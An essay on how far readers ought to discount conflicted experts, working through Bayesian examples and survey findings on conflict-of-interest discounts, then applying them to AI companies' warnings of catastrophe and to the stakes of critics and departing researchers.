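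Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of all. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something about the subject. AI developers also make claims that outsiders can check within months, such as benchmark scores. But nobody can build a track record on whether AI will cause human extinction, so readers have to judge those forecasts by other means.

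*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but argues that we should stop looking for a way to choose between the experts. This is a stronger objection to choosing between them than to adjusting one's confidence, because a reader who can't tell which expert is right can still recognise that one of them would have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

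### What a conflicted expert's word is worth

Bayes' rule makes the size of the discount precise. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two experts examine it, one independent and one employed by the manufacturer. The rates in the first two rows of this table are invented, and the other two rows follow from them.

| | Independent expert | Conflicted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "safe" if the product is safe | 90% | 99% |
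| Chance of saying "safe" if it is unsafe | 20% | 70% |
| Probability that it is safe if the expert says "safe" | 82% | 59% |
| Probability that it is unsafe if the expert says "unsafe" | 89% | 97% |

Suppose a product is as likely to be safe as unsafe. An independent expert calls 90% of safe products safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones, so a verdict of "safe" from this expert raises the probability of safety from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A conflicted expert calls 99% of safe products safe, but also 70% of unsafe ones, so the same verdict raises the probability only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.7), or 59%. But because the conflicted expert almost never calls a safe product unsafe, a verdict of "unsafe" from this expert raises the probability of danger to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.01), or 97%, compared with 89% for the same verdict from the independent expert.

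When an expert with a stake in a product calls it safe, that is still evidence of safety, though weak. It should make a reader less confident in the product only if the expert is more likely to call a product safe when it is unsafe than when it is safe, which would be strange even for someone paid to lie. The first argument, that he is paid and therefore wrong, depends on something like this being true.

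In Gujarat, pollution auditors failed 7% of plants on particulates, while engineering colleges failed 59%. If the auditors never failed a clean plant, they passed 52 of every 59 dirty ones, or 88%. Someone who knew the colleges' figures would have put the chance that a plant was clean at 41% before reading its audit. A pass raised that chance only to 44%, so it was almost worthless as evidence, but a fail was conclusive evidence that the plant was dirty.

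Deciding how far to discount an expert depends on knowing which answer the expert's interest favours, and this is harder to tell when an AI company wants its model to look both powerful and harmless.

### When several experts agree

Each additional conflicted expert who agrees can still add evidence. At the rates in the table, each "safe" from a conflicted expert multiplies the odds of safety by 1.41, and each one from an independent expert multiplies them by 4.5. Five conflicted experts who say "safe" would therefore raise the odds more than one independent expert would, but only if the five reached their views separately.

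Experts who share an employer probably didn't form their opinions independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. We learn nothing more by asking a follower, because the follower would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong. A second opinion adds weight only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. Someone who agrees with a colleague only 80% of the time still adds no weight if she is just as likely to agree when the colleague is wrong.

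In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail, for example, when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. A scientist who adopts a specialist's view without checking it may still know, as a layperson doesn't, which specialists are careful.

### How much readers discount

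Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans to measure how people react when they learn of a conflict of interest. Participants read the main finding of an imaginary paper and rated how much they believed it. They then learned something about its author, such as that she had taken a consulting fee from an interested company, and said how this changed their trust.

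On average, learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28%. The amount of money mattered surprisingly little. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results, since a researcher who sells results should be more tempted by $1 million than by $10,000.

Control over data affected trust more than money did. Trust fell by 52% when the company that supplied the data could review the paper before release, the largest drop in the survey. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12%. It also seems reasonable to discount outside evaluations somewhat when AI developers redact them, even if they remove only confidential information.

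People also took account of whether the result suited the interested party. Trust fell by 27% when a ride-sharing company's private data led to a conclusion that favoured the industry, but by only 13% when the conclusion was unfavourable. In the simple Bayesian example, an unfavourable conclusion should have raised trust. Perhaps readers worried that private data makes any result harder to check.

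Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When the author of a paper on trading strategies had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists reduced their trust by 15%, while economists who study industry and competition reduced theirs by 36%. The competition specialists were the more lenient group when the paper was about supermarket mergers and its author was a paid expert witness. Similarly, 78% of economists said their own disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% said the same of economists in general. This is a reason not to let AI researchers alone decide which of their connections matter.

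Barrios and colleagues also estimated how much less a conflicted paper is worth than one that readers know to be free of conflicts. This discount is larger than the fall in trust, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts and mark them all down a little in advance. If trust falls by a fraction r, and readers expect a fraction λ of papers to have conflicts, the discount is

r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

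In a leading economics journal, the share of papers with a potential conflict of interest was 0.39. Using that share as λ, with r = 0.28, gives a discount of 39%.

ProMarket published a criticism that accepts the logic of the discount but questions its assumptions, particularly the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. The discount would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts and 66% if they expected them in 80% of papers.

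The percentages also depend on how the researchers turned words into numbers. They counted "somewhat" reduced trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" reduced trust as a fall of 50%. The comparisons between kinds of conflict are therefore more reliable than the estimate of the effect's overall size.

### Whether readers discount the right amount

A survey of trust can't show how much trust conflicted papers deserve. To estimate that, Barrios and colleagues used earlier research on whether central banks can stimulate the economy by buying bonds. Every paper with a central bank author had found a significant effect on output, but only half of the other papers had. They calculated that a rational reader who knew this should trust a paper 16% less on learning that it had a central bank author.

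The closest case in their survey was an economist who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, which they report reduced trust by 14.5%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because 14.5% is the average of an 8% fall when the survey didn't mention the witness's pay and a 21% fall when it did. A government witness is also not much like a central banker.

The right discount probably depends more on the method than on the sponsor. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 articles on industry funding in medicine. By their figures, if independent studies have a 50% chance of a favourable result, industry-funded randomised trials have a 56% chance and industry-funded observational studies, in which researchers have many more choices to make, have a 96% chance. A reader who took 39% off everything would discount the trials too much and the observational studies far too little.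 A developer's risk report leaves at least as much room for judgement as an observational study.

Some stakes seem to have no effect. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) examined film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp. and Time Warner, which also owned film studios, and found no bias towards the parent company's films. A critic who exaggerates risks their reputation because anyone can watch the film and notice. Outsiders can't check most of an AI developer's safety claims so easily.

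People may also discount less in practice than they say they would. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* finds that experts were less likely to recommend medical articles to family doctors when the articles disclosed conflicts. Barrios and colleagues report the difference as between 7% and 16.5%, and suggest that the experts may have held back from a larger discount to avoid offending influential authors. In the economics journals that Barrios and colleagues studied, conflicted papers received about as many citations as other papers.

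### Are warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

The conflicted expert in the table was most convincing when he warned of danger. AI developers often warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and these warnings might therefore seem very persuasive. Critics reply that the warnings benefit the companies, because a product powerful enough to end civilisation also sounds capable of writing good software.

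Fear can also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that some large companies were encouraging fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

The evidence that AI companies' warnings are self-serving is mostly about incentives. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra showed security customers that the model was powerful, and Anthropic has funded candidates who want stricter rules. A warning can therefore benefit the company that gives it, but that doesn't show that anyone gave one for that reason, let alone that the danger isn't real. Lewis's rule protects AI companies here, just as it protects their critics in other cases.

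An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe. If warnings are good for business, the leaders might issue one 90% of the time if they are sincere and 60% of the time if they aren't. A warning then raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to only 60%. If warnings are bad for business, the rates might be 50% and 5%, and a warning would raise that probability to 91%.

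One way to test whether AI developers' warnings are marketing is to compare what they say in public and in private, because marketing should be more alarming than private conversation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers do the opposite, choosing their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press and expressing their fears in private (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his thread in Turkish). In the same thread, he wrote that AI developers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*).

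Anthropic expressed more concern about the pace of AI research in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one, which fits Coxon's account. But this evidence comes from only one witness and one report.

Another common objection is that if these people really believed in the danger, they would stop building AI. Coxon answers that many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed the risks. He says people at Anthropic have, but that they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

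That belief is very convenient for anyone whose job is to build AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Coxon as saying that there is "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Sinclair's sentence may therefore fit AI developers' beliefs about their rivals better than their beliefs about the danger. An engineer can keep her salary while believing AI might kill everyone, provided she also believes her leaving would make things worse.

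Comparing how worried industry and academic researchers are would be of limited help in judging bias. If researchers at AI companies were more worried, marketing could be the reason, but they may also have seen more capable models, and some joined because they were already worried. An anonymous survey would be more informative, since people who express worry only to help sell a product should express less of it when customers can't connect their answers to the company.

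### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when it costs the speaker money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. But he didn't know that when he refused, so his choice is good evidence that he meant what he said.

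Coxon gave up shares too. Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he wasn't obviously trying to help either company. His post did get well over 100 million views, and someone who hopes for a career as a public critic might think that attention worth giving up the shares for.

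These sacrifices, like the bankers' house purchases before the crash, are evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy. What the speaker claims to have seen also matters. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do in future. He can therefore report first-hand on his colleagues' fears and the atmosphere inside two companies, but his view of the danger itself is a forecast.

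Some current employees of the companies agreed with him. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Both work on preventing the harm they describe, so their work matters more if the danger is large. And if Hubinger means a figure close to 10%, he and Williams can hardly both be right, even though they have similar access to the technology.

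*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. This is harder to explain as self-interest, because a company might benefit if customers think its product is dangerously powerful, but not if they think the company has no idea what to do about the danger.

### The critics' own stakes

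The people who accuse AI companies of exaggerating have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, which strict rules might hurt. Their argument about incentives therefore applies to them as well, though it may still be right.

Academics who have spent years arguing that AI is overrated, or that it will kill us all, would be embarrassed to change their minds. Readers do not seem to worry much about this kind of stake. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers discount a paper by only 13% when its results match the author's earlier work, compared with 58% when a company that supplies the data can review the paper. When a paper contradicted its author's earlier book, economists trusted it slightly more.

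If safety organisations' donors welcome alarming findings, the organisations' reassurances should carry extra weight. METR's view that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk is an example, although METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation. When an organisation has interests on both sides, readers learn more by checking whether it has published findings that displeased its donors and others that displeased the companies than by adjusting their trust by a fixed amount.

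Kokotajlo's incentives have changed in a similar way. He took a financial risk to criticise OpenAI in 2024, but he now runs a nonprofit and is well known for his warnings. He would lose far more by concluding that AI is safe than by repeating that it is dangerous, so a change of mind would be more persuasive than another warning.
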